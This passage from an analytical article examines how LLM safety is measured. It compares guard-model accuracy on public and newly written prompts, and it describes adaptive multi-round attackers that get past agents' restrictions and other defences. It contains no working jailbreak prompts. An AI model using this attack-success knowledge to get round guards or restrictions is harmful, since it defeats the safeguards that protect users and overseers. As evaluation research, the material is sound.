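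The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These conversations are much less like the tests, in which the model itself has to act. With 3 million tokens of this data, the model did as well on the three tests as it had with 85 million tokens of test-like situations, and it did better on the audit.

If Anthropic had reported only the first three tests, the two models would have looked equally safe. The audit is Anthropic's own, and the team used an older version, so an outside test would be stronger evidence. Still, the result fits the Phi-4-mini experiments, where gains on one jailbreak benchmark barely appeared on the others.

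### Guard models on 145 new prompts

Sometimes a score falls on new prompts even when the kind of attack is not new. Naphade and colleagues saw this when they renewed AIR-BENCH's prompts, although the average drop was small. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found much larger drops among guards. It tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 private prompts written for the study. Accuracy is the share of prompts, harmful or harmless, that a guard labels correctly. The table shows nine of the guards, and its last column is calculated from the published totals.

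| Guard | Public (%) | Private (%) | Drop (points) | Drop on harmful prompts only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |
| LlamaGuard 3 1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
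| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 39 to 48 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |

The last column is there because about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the private ones. (These figures use the paper's total for harmless prompts, which is 100 lower than the sum of its counts by source.) A guard that calls almost everything safe gets the harmless prompts right, so it scores much better on the public set without being any better at spotting harm there.

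LlamaGuard 3 8B is the clearest case. Its accuracy fell by 26 points, but it was about equally bad at catching harmful prompts in both sets, with 21% to 22% of the public ones caught and 19% to 27% of the private ones. These figures are ranges because Young doesn't say how many of the ten harmless private prompts each guard labelled correctly. Qwen3Guard did detect harmful prompts less well in the private set, catching roughly a third of them compared with about 90% in the public set.

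Young suggests two explanations for the large drops. A guard may be overfitted, having learned the style of public benchmark prompts instead of what makes a request harmful. Or its training data may have been contaminated with the test prompts. The new prompts could also be harder, because their purpose is less explicit.

Greater difficulty probably explains part of the drop, since every guard that did well on the public prompts did much worse on the private ones. But it doesn't easily explain why the ranking changed. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts, compared with 82% for Granite Guardian 3.3 8B, but it caught at most 36% of the private ones, compared with at least 43% for Granite Guardian. If the private prompts were harder for every guard to the same degree, the order would stay the same, so something about the public prompts seems to suit Qwen3Guard in particular.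 With only 145 private prompts, each guard's private score has a margin of error of about eight points, so the reversal is likely but not certain.

Contamination is harder to establish, and Young says the study can't prove it. The guards as a group made errors on more than half of the jailbreaks in two of the public collections, so public availability alone doesn't make a prompt easy. This is evidence against contamination as a general explanation, but any one guard could still have trained on the test prompts.

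Some of the private prompts may also have debatable labels. One of the paper's examples asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. This is an ordinary question for anyone who works in security, so a guard that lets it through may be right. The labellers agreed closely with each other, but they could share an assumption that a guard's developers would reject.

A cleaner experiment would vary the prompts' age and style separately. Researchers could write new prompts in the explicit style of the public benchmarks, and rewrite the public requests in the style of the private ones. If a guard did well on the new explicit prompts but badly on the rewritten public ones, the problem would be style or difficulty. If it did badly on the new explicit prompts too, contamination would be much more likely.

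Young also recommends choosing guards by how little their accuracy drops, which could lead a buyer to a poor one. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, but it flagged only half of the harmful prompts and passed only two-thirds of the harmless ones. In 11% of cases it answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it. Accuracy on the private prompts is a better criterion than the size of the drop, because a guard that is consistently inaccurate can also have a small drop.

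The same study shows that a guard can be robust to one change and not to another. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point when Young gave the guard seven different sets of instructions, but it fell by 57 points on new prompts. Young takes the small variation as a sign of "true semantic understanding", which is hard to reconcile with the drop on new prompts.

### Adaptive attackers: the first turn and the next fourteen

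An adaptive attacker changes the attack based on how the model responds. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) is a benchmark that tests agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions, against such attackers. Each of its 21 scenarios forbids the agent from doing something, such as revealing certain information or taking a certain simulated action. A program checks whether the agent did it, which avoids many of the problems with judges.

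Another language model plays the attacker and has up to 15 rounds. It can see the agent's earlier responses, but the agent has no memory of earlier attempts. Three attackers faced three defending models in every scenario, for 945 contests in total. The attack success rate was between 0% and 1% on the attacker's first turn, and between 8.3% and 19.0% over all 15 rounds.

A developer who tested only the first turn would conclude that these agents almost never fail. But the gap between the first-turn and overall rates doesn't show how much adapting helped, because the attacker also had 15 tries. As with the repeated attempts discussed earlier, a small chance per try adds up. If every round had the same independent chance of success, a chance of only 0.6% would produce an overall rate of 8.3%, and 1.4% would produce 19.0%. Each defender took part in 315 contests, so a first-turn rate of 0% to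 1% means at most three successes, too few to rule out such probabilities. Researchers could isolate the effect of adapting by comparing these results with those of an attacker given 15 separate first turns and shown no responses.

Either way, a persistent attacker succeeds far more often than the first-turn score suggests. The multi-round figures are not upper limits, because the three attackers together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single attacker. But a real service might notice 15 suspicious requests in a row, which these agents could not do.

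Defenders with similar averages can also differ widely in individual scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 had an overall ASR of 8.3% and GPT-5.4 had 11.1%, close enough that Jain and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. In one scenario, though, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. Each defender faced 15 contests per scenario, so that scenario accounted for nine of Opus's 26 failures. Without it, the rates would be 5.7% for Opus and 11.3% for GPT-5.4. Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if every scenario ranks the defenders in the same order and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated, was only 0.21. For someone who plans to use an agent for one task, results from the scenarios most like that task are therefore more informative than the average.

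Defences that do well against fixed attacks can do badly against adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who tailored their methods to each defence got past most of the defences they tried, including many that had earlier seemed almost unbreakable. DARWIN's attacker shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The version with 150 strategies and up to 60 queries per request succeeded 84% of the time against the guard saved at 50 strategies, compared with 54% for the fixed attacks from excluded families. This comparison is only rough because the requests and strategies also differed.

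### Overfitting, new kinds of input and the worst case

When a safety gain fails to hold up, people often say that the model overfitted. That is only one of three possible problems, and they call for different evidence and different remedies. Let $r(a)$ be the rate at which attack $a$ succeeds against a model, $S$ the set of attacks used in training, $Q$ a distribution of attacks from outside that set, and $A$ all the attacks that someone could actually carry out. Then three quantities matter:

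$$\bar{r}_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{a \in S} r(a), \qquad \bar{r}_Q = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim Q}\,[r(a)], \qquad r_{\max} = \max_{a \in A}\, r(a).$$

Overfitting to the training attacks means that training lowers $\bar{r}_S$ much more than it lowers $\bar{r}_Q$. The AlphaSteer test gives direct evidence of overfitting, because when the training set changes and the six attacks stay the same, the defence can learn the attacks it had been missing. Kutasov and colleagues provide similar evidence for fine-tuning. In both cases training did little for the unseen tests, but there is no sign that it worsened performance on them. The remedy is more varied training, and the results from DARWIN and the beneficial-trait training suggest it can work.

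Failure on new kinds of input means that $\bar{r}_Q$ is high, whatever the reason. Young's results support the claim that most of the guards fail in this way, but they don't show that overfitting is the cause. LlamaGuard 3 8B did equally badly on old and new harmful prompts, so it has a high failure rate on new inputs without any sign of overfitting. Training such a guard on more varied data might help less than training it better on ordinary harmful requests.

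A model lacks worst-case robustness when $r_{\max}$ is high, meaning that at least one feasible attack usually works. Jain and colleagues' results bear on worst-case robustness but not on overfitting, because the team didn't vary how the defenders were trained. A model can have a low $\bar{r}_S$ and $\bar{r}_Q$ but an $r_{\max}$ close to 1. Suppose 99 of 100 attacks never work on a model and the other one always does. The model's average ASR is 1%, but an attacker who can try all 100 will succeed every time.

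No experiment can measure $r_{\max}$, because no one can try every attack. An adaptive test gives only a lower bound, which rises as attackers get more skilled or have more time.

The worst case matters most for harms such as weapons or serious cybercrime, where a single determined attacker can be enough to cause serious damage. A fall in the average attack success rate is weak evidence about whether that person will succeed.

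### What a fixed test is still good for

A fixed set of attacks keeps the attacker constant, which an adaptive test usually can't do. Suppose a developer runs an adaptive test on one version of a model in January and the next in June. If the ASR rises, the model may have become less safe, or the language model used as the attacker may have improved. Running the same saved prompts on both versions removes the second explanation. Similarly, Qi and colleagues ran each saved attacker against each saved guard, which let them separate progress in attack from progress in defence.

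Fixed tests can also show that an old weakness has returned. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) includes a replay test, in which the team reruns saved attacks on the model they originally beat and then on other models. A developer can likewise rerun saved attacks after every round of safety tuning. If an attack that used to fail starts to work, something has gone wrong. When an attack stops working, the developer may have fixed only that wording, so a few new variations are worth trying.

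Saved attacks are a reasonable stand-in for attacks by people who copy a known jailbreak from the internet. Running them takes little compute, so a team can repeat them many times, with the same number of tries and the same judge each time, and measure small changes precisely.

To claim that a gain extends to new kinds of attack, a team needs to leave whole kinds out of training and report results for each one separately, before and after tuning. If the team also claims that the model resists determined attackers, it needs to run the same adaptive attacker from scratch against both versions, with the same budget. Replaying attacks developed against the old version on the new one would make tuning look more effective than it is, because the attacker could not adapt to the change.
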